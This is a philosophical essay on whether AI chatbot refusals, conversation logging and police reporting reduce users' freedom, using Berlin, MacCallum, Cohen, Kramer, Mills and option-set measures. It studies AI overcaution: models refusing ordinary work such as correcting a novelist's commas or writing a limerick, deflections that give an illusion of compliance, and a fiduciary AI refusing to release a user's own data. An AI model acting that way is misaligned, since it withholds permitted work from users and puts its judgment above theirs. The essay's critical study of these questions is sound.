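# How Much AI Refusal, Logging and Reporting Policies Reduce Users' Freedom

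## Refusals, logs, reports and the meanings of freedom

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, decide what their systems will do for users and what happens to users' records. They train the models to decline some requests, they keep records of conversations, and they occasionally give a user's details to the police. A government can make the same decisions, and *gatekeeper* is a useful word for whoever makes them. How far these decisions reduce users' freedom depends partly on facts, such as what models refuse and who reads the records, and partly on what "freedom" means, since political philosophers use the word in several incompatible ways.

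A hypothetical novelist asks ChatGPT to work out, step by step, how the villain in her thriller would get a bomb into a courthouse. The model declines. Software flags the conversation as possibly violent, and a reviewer reads it, sees that it is fiction and closes the matter. Each step follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If the reviewer had found an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI would have notified the police.

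The refusal changed what she could get from ChatGPT. The record did not change what she saw, but it gave other people information about her. A report would have brought in the police, who can search her house. Each of these can happen without the others. A model can refuse a request that nobody later reviews, a company can store years of chats in which the model answered everything, and a company could report a question to the police even though the model had answered it in full.

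### Kinds of refusal

A *refusal* is a response in which a model declines all or part of what the user asked, openly or by deflecting. Models sometimes say they can't help and then help, or say they will and then don't, so the taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts responses by whether they carry out the user's explicit request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) applies a similar test to requests for help in getting round rules. In an open refusal, which the paper calls a "hard refusal", the model declines with minimal engagement. In a deflection, it writes at length, perhaps offering sympathy or general information, but the user still cannot do what they asked about. Two people who checked 200 of these classifications agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automated judge, so the two kinds of refusal are fairly easy to tell apart in practice.

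A partial answer supplies only some of what the user requested. OpenAI deliberately moved towards such answers with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help remains possible, whereas older methods trained models either to comply or to refuse. Under the newer training, the novelist would probably get a tense courthouse scene without the working details, which is better for her than an outright refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats partial answers as an important middle ground between complying and refusing. It defines them as general, non-actionable information with no explicit sign of refusal, which creates an "illusion of compliance". That illusion may lead a user to think the partial answer is all there is. After an open refusal, the user would know to look for a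 *substitute*, meaning another route to the same thing, such as a library, a search engine or a different model.

Other limits apply to a user's account. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The signals may include the topics a user raises and the times of day they use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, and the estimate can override the birth date the user gave at sign-up. OpenAI now automatically moves accounts that the software classifies as belonging to minors into a restricted version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). An adult misclassified as a minor can leave this version by showing a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

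Companies can also require identity checks for abilities that no user has by default. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for computer security work gives approved users what it calls "reduced refusals", so the same request to analyse malware may succeed for one person and fail for another. According to Biometric Update, the vetting includes a government ID check, and individuals cannot apply for the highest tier. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users that they may have to show a physical ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities.

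An account ban amounts to refusing every future request. OpenAI also bans the same person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, though the person can appeal.

### Kinds of logging and reporting

*Logging* means keeping records of conversations that the provider's software or staff can later read. The stakes for the user depend on how long the provider keeps the records, who can read them and whether they can be linked to the user's name.

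How long a company keeps a chat can vary widely, as Anthropic's consumer terms show. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user has agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If an automated system flags a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the system's score for up to seven, so it can hold the score for five years after deleting the text. It can also keep chats when the law requires it or to resolve disputes.

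At OpenAI, automated systems scan users' content at scale, and trained reviewers read what the systems flag. Most users' chats may therefore never be read by a person, but no user can be sure that hers won't be.

Records also differ in how easily they can be traced to a person. A de-identified training copy is the hardest to trace, an ordinary account is easier, and an account whose owner has shown a passport is easier still. (Persona holds the ID images for Anthropic, which can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when it reviews an appeal.) An identity check therefore links logging to refusal, because the user gets fewer refusals by making herself easier to identify.

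*Reporting* is passing a user's identity or conversations to the police or another outside party. The police matter most, but OpenAI may also alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It gives the parents only the information they need to support the teenager's safety, without access to the conversations.

### Three measures of freedom

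The usual starting point is Isaiah Berlin's Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which separates the question of how large an area a person can act in without interference from other people from the question of who or what controls her. The first question concerns negative liberty, or *non-interference*. A person is free in this sense to the extent that other people do not prevent her from acting. Only people count as obstacles, so on Berlin's view someone who cannot read because he is blind lacks an ability but has lost no political freedom. Berlin writes that coercion implies deliberate interference, but he also allows that people can oppress others without meaning to, so it is unclear how he would classify a mistaken refusal by software.

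Berlin's second question concerns positive liberty, the condition of being one's own master. For example, when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, ChatGPT for Teens can steer him to a study mode that asks guiding questions. A defender could argue that this leaves him more in command of himself, since his wish to learn has prevailed over his wish to finish. Berlin distrusted this kind of argument because rulers had used it to coerce people in the name of their "real" selves. He accepted that stopping someone may be good for him, but denied that this means he hasn't been stopped.

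Berlin conceded that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, or freedom from interference. Republicans (in the tradition that goes back to Rome, not the American party) think this shows that non-interference is the wrong measure of freedom, and propose *non-domination* instead. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives their standard case, a slave whose kindly master mostly leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, this slave has a good deal of it, and gains more as he learns to keep the master in a good mood. Republicans answer that he is unfree throughout because he lives under *domination*, meaning that another person has the power to interfere in his choices at will and with impunity, whether or not he uses it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies the idea to algorithms and quotes the philosopher Philip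 Pettit's requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. A permissive AI company that can rewrite its rules next week looks something like the kindly master. The likeness weakens if users have *exit*, the ability to leave for another provider without too much trouble or expense, because the slave cannot leave.

The remaining measure is based on a person's *option set*, the things she could do if she chose to. Berlin suggested in a footnote that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open to her, how easy each is to carry out, how much each matters in her plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open or close them, and what value her society puts on them. He doubted that anyone could calculate this exactly, since possibilities are not "discrete entities like apples", though philosophers and economists have since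 built formal measures. This approach differs from the others in two ways. On some versions, it doesn't matter who closed an option, so a day's outage at ChatGPT reduces a user's freedom as much as a day's ban. The set can also grow, so the novelist may have more options with a chatbot that refuses her courthouse plan than she had before chatbots existed.

### Saying who is free, from what, to do what

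Many disputes about freedom persist because the two sides use the same words to make different claims. To clear up such disputes, the American legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that every intelligible claim about the freedom of agents has three parts and takes the form "x is free from y to do z", where x is an agent, y is a constraint or barrier, and z is something to do or become. If a speaker leaves out a part, the context has to supply it. MacCallum thought that Berlin's two camps shared one concept of freedom but disagreed about what can count as x, y or z, for instance whether a person's own irrational desires can be a barrier.

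The schema helps answer whether the refusal made the novelist unfree. If the action in the last place is "get the plan from ChatGPT", the refusal is a barrier to it. If the action is "write the chapter", the refusal may not be a barrier, because she can read old trial reports or invent the details. A critic of the company will tend to say that the refusal kept her from getting the plan, while a defender will tend to say that it didn't keep her from writing the chapter, and both can be right. For logging, the barrier would have to be something like the fear that someone will read the conversation, and the action something like asking a frank question about an illness.

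In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner described the belief in one such formula as among the most widely accepted claims in the field. Berlin did not accept it. According to an Open University course text, he replied that some important cases of freedom do not fit the three-part form. One such case might be a user who objects to logging but cannot name anything it stops her from doing. MacCallum could answer that she wants to be free to talk unobserved, which supplies the third part of the formula. It is hard to settle in general whether talking unobserved is a real action or only a restatement of her objection. It is still useful to ask critics of logging to try to name what it stops them from doing.

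### Less free, worse off, wronged

Someone described as less free may have lost one specific freedom or have less freedom overall. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that philosophers have tried to make sense of overall freedom only in the last three decades, and that some think the effort is misplaced. For Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls, talk of maximal or equal liberty is shorthand for an adequate list of particular liberties, which they choose on other grounds. If there is such a thing as overall freedom, it can grow even when a specific freedom is lost. For example, an AI product's refusal can take away one freedom in a year when the product has given the user a hundred new things to do.

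Freedom also differs from the value of freedom. A refusal to write a rude limerick and a refusal to explain the safe dose of a medicine may each close one option, but the second plainly matters more. Berlin's example was an Egyptian peasant who needs clothes and medicine before he needs personal liberty. Berlin insisted that the liberty is still the same thing that a professor enjoys. He did not keep to this distinction strictly, since his footnote on the extent of freedom counts the importance of each possibility. If all options count equally, refusing the limerick reduces freedom as much as refusing to explain the dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether, if important options count for more, overall freedom adds anything to the simpler idea that people should have the options that are valuable.

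Finally, a policy can reduce freedom and still be justified. If a man asks a chatbot which poison would kill his wife without showing up in an autopsy, a refusal may reduce his freedom and still be right. Some philosophers would deny that it reduces his freedom at all. John Locke wrote that a fence which only keeps us from bogs and precipices hardly deserves the name of confinement, and he held that liberty does not include licence to do wrong. Robert Nozick and others have since defended similar definitions. These definitions have some appeal, since few people would say that the man has lost any liberty. But under them, asking whether a refusal reduces freedom does not help us judge the company that refuses. A company convinced that its refusals are justified would have to conclude that it had never made anyone less free, and its critics could not dispute this without first showing that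 the refusals were unjustified. MacCallum warned against treating the question of whether an interference is legitimate as part of the question of whether it is an interference at all. Berlin made the same point about sacrifice, arguing that a person may be right to give up freedom for justice but still has less freedom afterwards.

On this neutral usage, saying that a policy makes users less free, or no less free, doesn't show whether it wrongs them. For example, a company that promises to delete chats but secretly keeps them wrongs its users, even if none of them ever loses an option as a result.

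## Whether a refusal interferes with the user

A company whose model refuses a request can plausibly say that it has taken nothing from the user. The novelist couldn't plan a courthouse bombing before she opened ChatGPT, she still can't after it declines, and nobody has stopped her from doing anything. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A person is unfree to do something only if another person prevents her from doing it, or would prevent her if she tried.
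2. A company whose model declines a request only withholds its own help.
3. Withholding help doesn't prevent anyone from doing anything.
4. So a refusal leaves the user as free as she was before she asked.

This *non-assistance argument* is hard to dismiss because someone who accepts it can still agree that the refusal was silly, that it wasted the novelist's afternoon and that the company should have answered. The argument also does not rely on the company's own freedom to decline, which could justify refusals even if they did reduce users' freedom.

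In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, snow has blocked my front door from the outside, and you could easily clear it but don't. Several philosophers, including Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer, hold that your failure to help doesn't make me unfree to leave, because the snow is stopping me and you didn't put it there. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's refusal doesn't make the novelist unfree, because OpenAI didn't cause her ignorance of how her villain would do it.

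### What counts as prevention

Steiner, Kramer and Ian Carter have developed the strictest modern version of negative liberty. Garnett (2022) describes it in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* as the view that a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents her from making. On this view, she is unfree to do something if another person's action has made it impossible, whether or not that person meant to or was right to. People with very different morals can therefore agree on whether someone is unfree, which is a large part of the view's appeal.

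This test seems to favour the company less clearly when the company refuses to give information, because Kramer allows that ignorance can limit freedom. If the code to a combination lock is hidden somewhere in a prisoner's cell, his freedom to open the lock depends partly on how likely he would be to find the code if he looked. A refusal therefore barely affects the user's freedom if any search engine would turn up the information, but leaves her without it if she has no other source.

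The novelist may be stuck without being unfree. Kramer calls a person unfree to do something only if other people prevent her from doing it and she could otherwise have done it. He calls her free to do it only if she is able to. That leaves some things she is neither free nor unfree to do, and for the novelist, planning the bombing is presumably one of them. Steiner has no such middle category, so on his view she is free to plan it even though she can't. Both would deny that the refusal made her unfree, but Kramer would say that an answer would have given her a freedom she lacked, while Steiner would say she already had it.

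Kramer imagines that Bob abducts Kathy and puts her in a shed but forgets to lock the door. Kathy assumes it is locked and never tries the handle. Kramer says she is free to leave and merely fails to use her freedom. By the same reasoning, a user who is deflected with a vague answer and takes it to be all there is to know remains free to find out the rest, since she could do so with a quick search. This result is awkward, because the vague answer seems to interfere with her more than an open refusal would have.

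Garnett thinks that accounts of negative freedom based only on prevention are incomplete, because negative freedom also requires the absence of coercion. In his main example, A implants a chip in B's heart and can kill B at any moment by pressing a button. B obeys every order. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. A no longer prevents B from doing anything, but B is as much under A's control as before.

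A bare refusal isn't coercion in this sense, because it doesn't get the user to do anything. A refusal with a warning is different. Suppose a company tells a user that it will close her account if she asks again. She can still ask or keep the account, but she can't do both. Carter and Kramer count the loss of that combination as a loss of freedom. If the company is bluffing, she has lost no freedom on their view, but on Garnett's view a bluff that works on her still makes her less free.

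*Constraints on freedom* (Miller, 1983) defends a different test, on which an obstacle makes a person unfree if someone else is morally responsible for it. Omissions can count under this test. Some philosophers who take this approach would say that you do make me unfree by leaving the snow there, at least if clearing it was easy or was your job. The claim that withholding help never prevents anything is then too sweeping. If a company sells a model as a coding assistant and the model declines to write ordinary code, the company looks responsible for leaving the customer without it. It is much harder to see why OpenAI would be responsible for the novelist's ignorance of explosives.

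Under Miller's test, two people can agree about every fact of a refusal and still disagree about whether it reduced anyone's freedom, because they disagree about what AI companies should do for people. This is a milder form of the problem with Locke's fence, because responsibility isn't the same as blame, and a person can be responsible for an obstacle that she was right to put there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ilkin Huseynli, who co-wrote the entry, recently suggested that the tests may converge. If "responsible" means only that we can ask someone to answer for an obstacle, then people are responsible for whatever obstacles their actions cause.

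G. A. Cohen's *Freedom and Money* (2001) also challenges the premise that the company only withholds its own help. Cohen argues against Berlin's view that poor people have freedom but lack the means to use it. He imagines a woman who can't afford the train to Glasgow to visit her sister. She is physically able to board, but if she does, the conductor will put her off. Likewise, the staff at Selfridges will stop a shopper who tries to leave with a sweater she hasn't paid for. For Cohen, owning something means having a right to interfere with other people's use of it, and the point of money is to remove that interference. He sees no difference, as far as freedom goes, between an airline that turns back a passenger without a ticket and a state that turns back one without a passport.

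The same reasoning applies to chatbots. ChatGPT runs on machines that the novelist has no right to control. If she tried to access the model directly and run it without its training to refuse, people would stop her, with police help if necessary. Cohen counts a person as unfree if others *would* interfere, even if she never tries, since she may hold back because she knows they would stop her.

This is a good argument, but it establishes less than a critic of refusals might want. The sweater already exists, whereas the courthouse plan doesn't exist until the model writes it. A tailor who declines to make someone a coat isn't keeping her from an existing coat. A chatbot falls between the shop and the tailor, because the plan doesn't exist but the machine that would write it does, and no employee would have to do any work. The argument also applies to all property, so my neighbour's bicycle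 lock interferes with me in the same way. Cohen accepts this, and says that every society imposes some unfreedoms and that we can't condemn a society merely for that. So on his account a refusal may well interfere with the user, as nearly all property interferes with people who don't own it.

In Cohen's Selfridges example, a customer can get the goods by paying, but paying for an AI service doesn't reliably prevent a refusal. A subscriber can meet the same refusal as someone on a free account. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, users can get past refusals by being approved after an identity check.

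Cohen also quotes Berlin as saying that people lose freedom through the closing of doors "or failure to open them". On that wording, withholding help can itself reduce freedom, though Cohen notes that Berlin's usage wasn't consistent.

### The baseline problem

According to the non-assistance argument, the user is as free "as before", but whether that is true depends largely on which "before" we choose. Under Kramer's definition, others make a person unfree by preventing what she could *otherwise* have done, and the word "otherwise" raises the same difficulty. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about picking locks until Tuesday, when an update makes it decline them.

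Compared with a world in which nobody had built the chatbot, the user lost nothing on Wednesday, and the company gave her everything else the chatbot does. But by that standard, a company could cut off any user for any reason, including her religion, without making her less free. A world without chatbots would also differ from today's in other ways. If a town closes its reference library because everyone now asks a chatbot, a refusal can leave a resident with less than she would have had if nobody had invented chatbots.

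A comparison with Monday gives the opposite answer, since she could ask about locks then and can't now. Cohen's paper opens with a similar case, in which a poor woman says that she no longer feels free to visit her sister because the special bus service has stopped running. He thinks she is right. (His argument about conductors doesn't fully explain why, since no conductor can remove her from a bus that no longer runs. Presumably the point is that people will stop her from using the remaining routes.) But this baseline treats identical policies differently. If a rival chatbot has declined questions about locks since its launch, users of both products can do the same things on Wednesday, yet only the first company counts as having made its users less free. Companies could therefore avoid being counted as reducing freedom by launching with the strictest rules they could get away with and relaxing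 them later.

We could instead ask what the company owes the user. If she paid for a year of a service advertised as a locksmiths' reference, the update took away something she was entitled to, though perhaps not if she is a burglar. People often complain about refusals in these terms. But this approach has the same problem as Locke's fence, because we must settle the ethics before we can say whether anyone is less free.

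Someone who holds the causal view would naturally compare a refusal with what would have happened if the company hadn't acted. Companies train their models to decline, and without that training the same model would often have answered. This makes a refusal look more like creating an obstacle than failing to remove one. A company might reply that it would never have released the model without this training, so the real alternative was no model at all. That may well be true if the untrained model would provide bomb plans, but it is hard to believe that a company would withhold a model because it would write rude limericks.

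None of these baselines seems correct for every purpose. But a claim that someone is *less* free needs a comparison as well as MacCallum's three parts, and people who argue about refusals usually leave the comparison out. A claim that includes one, such as "less free than on Monday", is clear and often easy to check.

### A locksmith, a library, a word processor and a well

The case most favorable to the company is a locksmith who refuses to open a customer's safe because he doesn't like the look of her. He didn't lock the safe, and opening it would take his skill and time. She is as able to open it as she was before she called him, or as she would be in a world without locksmiths. Unless he had promised to come, he probably owed her nothing. If a child were inside the safe, Miller's test could give a different answer.

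Suppose a library withdraws a book. The reader doesn't need the librarian's skill, because yesterday she could have taken the book off the shelf herself. Now she can't read it there because someone removed it. On the causal view, this makes her unfree to read it there, even if the librarian had excellent reasons for removing it. If the library had never bought the book, she would also be unable to read it there, but not because anyone had removed it. This difference seems to matter, even though she can read the same books in both cases.

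A word processor that won't type a certain sentence is a harder case for the non-assistance argument. The writer has already thought of the sentence and is doing the work of writing it, and the software gets in her way. If this counted as merely withholding help, so would almost any obstruction. A landlord who bricked up a tenant's door could say that he was no longer helping her to get out. The writer still has a pen, so her loss may be small, but someone else's interference caused it.

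On Cohen's account, the owner of the only well in a desert interferes with thirsty travellers because he would keep them away by force. He would interfere in the same way if there were a dozen other wells, but the interference matters far more when there are none. On Miller's test, the lack of another well may also give him a duty to let them drink, in which case even refusing to lower the bucket could make them unfree. On the strict causal view, withholding help doesn't become prevention just because the owner has no competitors. The baseline depends on whether he found the well or dug it, because if he dug it, there would have been no water without him.

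The refusal of the courthouse plan is closest to the locksmith's, because the novelist lacks the knowledge and the model would have done nearly all the work. The cases differ in that the model's help wouldn't take up anyone's evening, and one company's policy applies to all its users at once, whereas someone refused by one locksmith can usually go to another. Still, if this were the only kind of refusal, the non-assistance argument would be mostly right.

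Refusals of other requests are different. Suppose the novelist pastes in her own chapter and asks the model to correct the commas, and the model declines because the chapter mentions a bomb. She has supplied the content and wants to use the model only as a tool, so this case is closer to the word processor. If the model corrected such chapters last month and an update made it stop, the library is the better comparison. How close a refusal comes to the well depends on what substitutes the user has and how badly she needs the answer.

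The argument fails most clearly when an AI system controls something that belongs to the user. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a system that manages sensitive data from a user's brain and has a duty to act in her interests. She decides that the benefits of sharing the data with a company outweigh the risks, but the system judges the company untrustworthy and refuses. She is asking for her own data, not for knowledge or skill that she lacks. If she can reach it only through the system, the refusal stops her from giving away what is hers, much as a bank clerk would if he disapproved of a customer's charity and wouldn't release her money. The paper proposes that the system warn her, suggest less invasive options and go ahead once she shows that she understands. That is much better than a flat refusal, though the system still decides whether she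 has understood. The same problem could arise with an AI agent that runs a user's email or files, if the user has no other way to reach them.

### Mills on guardrails

Kevin Mills's *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024) focuses on the people who decide on refusals. Mills, a philosopher, defines guardrails as restrictions on what a technology can do that keep people from misusing it, by some standard of misuse. He accepts that companies can have excellent reasons to install guardrails and sometimes have a duty to. He objects to *unrestricted* authority to install them, which he thinks is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. He would allow guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse or to stop people from using the technology to violate others' rights, and in the second case only if the guardrail is a proportionate means of doing so. Mills admits that people will misuse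 some technologies under this rule, but he thinks liberty is worth it.

Mills's worry began with who controls the technology. The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023) reports a talk to students and staff at Andover in which he recalled growing up in the 1990s with computers that he could take apart and learn from. He said AI is different because ordinary people lack the computing power or data to build such a model, so they may only ever use the technology on a few large companies' terms. A restriction on a company's server interferes with users more than one they can remove, because they have to accept it to use the model. The better the models that people can download and modify, the weaker this worry becomes.

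The rule is fairly demanding when applied to particular requests. It lets a model check with the user before deleting a folder of family photographs, since the user probably didn't mean to do that. It also lets a model refuse a man who wants an undetectable poison to use on his wife. But it doesn't let a model refuse to write a rude limerick, and it apparently doesn't let one refuse to advise an adult who wants to complete a two-week fast and understands the dangers. She isn't mistaken about what the model will do, and nobody's rights are at stake.

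The non-assistance argument suggests an obvious objection. Limits of this sort are familiar from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may exercise power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. But that principle restricts coercion, and if declining to write a limerick coerces nobody, it is unclear why a company should need so weighty a reason to decline. Kevin Mills's best reply is probably that respecting someone's freedom involves more than not blocking her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea, that people can reasonably object to a limit others impose even on something they were already unable to do. A user might likewise object to a company deciding which jokes are fit for her, even if she could never have written the limerick herself. This reply works better against a company that claims a general right to supervise its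 users than against one that just doesn't want to produce limericks.

The novelist is a hard case for the permission to protect rights because she isn't going to violate anyone's. The company refuses her because someone else might send the same words and mean them. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* raises the parallel question of whether, under the older principle, legitimate interference is limited to conduct that is itself harmful. If Kevin Mills's rule allows interference only with would-be violators, a company that can't tell them apart from novelists will have to answer both. If it also allows interference with innocent people whenever that helps to prevent violations, whether a refusal is justified depends almost entirely on whether it is proportionate. A company would then have to estimate how many attacks a refusal prevents and how much fiction writing it hinders, and it would usually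 be judging its own product. People also disagree about which rights there are, so a company with a broad enough view of privacy or reputation could justify a great many refusals.

Mills's definition of a guardrail is also a problem because it depends on the makers' reasons. A cooking app that can't discuss politics because its makers only cared about cooking has no guardrail in Mills's sense. If the makers blocked politics because they thought users would misuse it, the app has a guardrail, which the rule forbids unless it serves a permitted purpose. Neither app will discuss politics with the user, so on the causal view of freedom the makers' reasons make no difference. Someone who cares mainly about respect can say that those reasons are what matters.

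## Measuring freedom by the options left open

A refusal may leave the novelist with fewer options, whether or not it interferes with her. Measures of freedom that use her option set are based mainly on this reduction. If she had ten options before the refusal and has nine after it, she seems to have lost a tenth of something. Economists and philosophers have argued since about 1990 over what she has lost and how to count it.

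### The case for counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank option sets by how much freedom they offer. They started with a finite list of everything a person might do, worded so that she can choose only one item at a time. An option set is any selection from that list with at least one item in it. They assumed very little about the ranking: every set offers at least as much freedom as itself, and if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They didn't even assume that we can compare every pair of sets. They then added three axioms:

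1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two sets with one option each offer the same amount of freedom.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* A set of two options offers more freedom than a set with only one of those two.
3. *Independence.* Take any option that is in neither A nor B. A offers at least as much freedom as B if, and only if, this is still true after we add the option to both.

Each of these conditions sounds harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A has at least as many options.

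Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof that goes roughly as follows. By the first axiom, all sets with one option tie. Suppose all sets of two also tie, and compare two sets of three. If they share an option, we remove it from both. The remaining pairs tie, so by independence the original sets tie too. If the sets share nothing, we replace one option in the second set with one from the first. This altered set shares an option with each of the original sets, so it ties with both, and they tie with each other. The same step takes us from sets of one to sets of two, from sets of three to sets of four, and so on.

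We still have to show that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. The second axiom ranks a pair of options above either option alone. Independence lets us add the same further options to both sides, so any set ranks above the same set with one option missing. To compare a set of five with a set of three, we drop two options from the five. The full set of five ranks above the three options that remain, and those tie with the original set of three, so the set of five ranks above the set of three.

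If we measure freedom by counting options, every refusal that really closes an option reduces a chatbot user's freedom by exactly one, however much or little the option matters to her. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", so their theorem is partly a reason to doubt the axioms that lead to it.

Foster loosened the axioms to find out which one leads to counting options. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, only one more ranking becomes possible, and it ranks all sets equally. If we also drop the half of independence that lets us remove a shared option from both sides, we can count options up to some cap and then stop. With a cap of a hundred, a user with a thousand options could lose nine hundred of them and be as free as before. But as long as we keep the first axiom, we can't avoid some form of counting. Under that axiom,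 a person whose only option is a good career is exactly as free as a person whose only option is a bad one. Foster thinks this makes sense if we know nothing about the options except that they differ, but we usually know more.

### Duplicates, bad options and changed minds

A traveller who can go by train or by blue car seems to have more freedom than one who can go by blue car or by red car, though each has two options. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Côté 2021) reviews several attempts to deal with such cases. Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting similar options into types and counting the types. Something like this is necessary for chatbots, because a user can phrase one request in a thousand ways, and a model that declines all of them should not count as closing a thousand options. Counting types also means that a user with six chatbots that decline the same requests is hardly freer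 than a user with one.

Accounting for how much options differ is harder. One plausible rule is that, of two options that could be added to a set, the one that adds more freedom is the one that differs more from the option most like it in the set. Martin van Hees proved that no transitive ranking can always follow this rule once there are at least four possible options. Other measures of diversity avoid his result, but they have to give up the rule.

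Some options also seem to add nothing to a person's freedom. Amartya Sen's example is a person with several attractive lives open to her who gains the option of being beheaded at dawn. He concluded that the extent of her freedom depends partly on what she prefers.

The simplest way to take preferences into account is to rank sets of options by the option the person likes best in each. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On this ranking, she is just as free if engineering is the only career open to her as if every career were. The ranking also implies that a company could refuse a user everything except her favourite task without making her less free, which is hard to believe. And it doesn't allow for the user wanting something else next year.

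Foster describes a better ranking for people who are unsure what they will want. We list every set of preferences the user might have, and say that a set of options A offers at least as much freedom as a set B only if, under each of those preferences, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. If the user might want either medical or legal advice, a chatbot that refuses to give medical advice can't be ranked against one that refuses to give legal advice, which seems right.

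According to Côté, Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting an additional option only if some rational person could prefer it to the others. The limerick passes this test, and being beheaded doesn't. Whether the courthouse plan passes depends on how we describe it. Perhaps no reasonable person wants to plan a bombing, but a reasonable novelist may well want a plan for her villain. A company that chose the first description could conclude that its refusal reduced nobody's freedom. This brings back the problem with Locke's fence, because the measurement would then depend partly on the company's view of what people should want.

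Preferences can also change in response to what is allowed. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom by just the options he likes best, the ban reduces it only until his preference changes. Similarly, a user who never gets frank answers about drugs may stop wanting such answers.

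One common solution is to use the preferences that it would be *reasonable* for Bob to have. Costella thinks the price is too high. People disagree about what is reasonable, and if we try to work it out from Bob's own deeper values, we need to know what those values are and how each of them ranks his options. She proposes to keep his actual preferences but to use them differently. Having options matters partly because we express what we care about by turning some of them down. An option adds to this kind of self-expression if it meets three conditions:

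1. The person can compare it, all things considered, with her favourite option.
2. She isn't indifferent between the two.
3. It isn't worse than her favourite in every respect that she cares about.

After the ban, Bob ranks farming first, but presumably he still has some concern that favours medicine, such as wanting to heal people. Costella argues that this holds on all the main philosophical accounts of how preferences adapt, because people who adapt change how much weight they give each concern, not which option it favours. The option of medicine therefore still counts towards Bob's freedom, and he had more freedom when he could choose between the two careers, whatever he now says he prefers.

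This reply also works well for refusals, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which wishes are reasonable. For most users, everything they care about counts against having a plan to bomb a courthouse, so on this measure they lose nothing when a model refuses to supply one. The novelist does lose something, because wanting her chapter to be realistic gives her a reason to have the plan.

But the reply doesn't cover every case. If a user is indifferent between two chatbots, losing one takes away no self-expression, although she now depends entirely on the other. Costella allows that an option of this kind might add to her freedom in some other way. Costella also accepts that the reply doesn't help when an oppressive society has shaped a person's concerns. A woman who grew up believing that questions about sex are shameful in every respect may have no concern that favours asking one. On this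 measure, she then loses no freedom when a chatbot refuses to answer, yet hers is the sort of case in which we would most want to find a loss.

### Carter's share of possible actions

Ian Carter thinks measures of freedom should leave out preferences entirely. On his view, freedom is valuable apart from any particular use of it, much as money is useful to people who haven't decided what to buy. A newly released prisoner is glad to be able to do things, even if they have nothing particular in mind.

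As Côté explains it, Carter's measure starts from a formula of Hillel Steiner's. If F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from doing, and U is the number that other people prevent, her freedom is F / (F + U). Carter applies the formula to sets of actions that a person could perform together or one after another, not only to single actions.

This is how a genuine threat to close a user's account if she asks again shows up in the measure. Asking or not asking, and keeping the account or giving it up, make four combinations, and the threat reduces her share from four out of four to three out of four. (Asking a question and staying unrecorded is another combination that a company can take away.)

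The formula gives strange results when a new product arrives. Suppose a woman is free to do 900 things and other people prevent her from doing 100, so her score is 0.9. A new chatbot then lets her do 100 more things and refuses her 50. If those refusals count as prevention, her score falls to 1,000 out of 1,150, or about 0.87, even though she can do everything she could do before and 100 things more. If the company is only withholding help, the number of things she is prevented from doing stays at 100 and her score rises to about 0.91. So whether the chatbot made her freer by this measure depends on whether the non-assistance argument is right.

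The result also depends on the formula. Côté points out that Steiner supports his formula only by arguing that freedom should go up with F and down with U, and that many other formulas also meet this condition. One is F minus U, which raises the woman's score from 800 to 850 even if every refusal counts as prevention.

We also need to know what counts as one action. When the novelist presses Enter, she moves a finger, sends a request, does research for chapter nine and uses up part of her daily allowance. If each description counts as a separate action, she may have done infinitely many things. Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that there is only one action here, a bodily movement, which we can describe in several ways. But then someone who can start an avalanche by clapping would be no freer than someone whose clap does nothing. Carter therefore weights each movement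 by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences would take up. He divides space and time into small units to keep the total finite, and he counts overlapping consequences only once, so being able to fire a gun with the left hand as well as the right adds little freedom.

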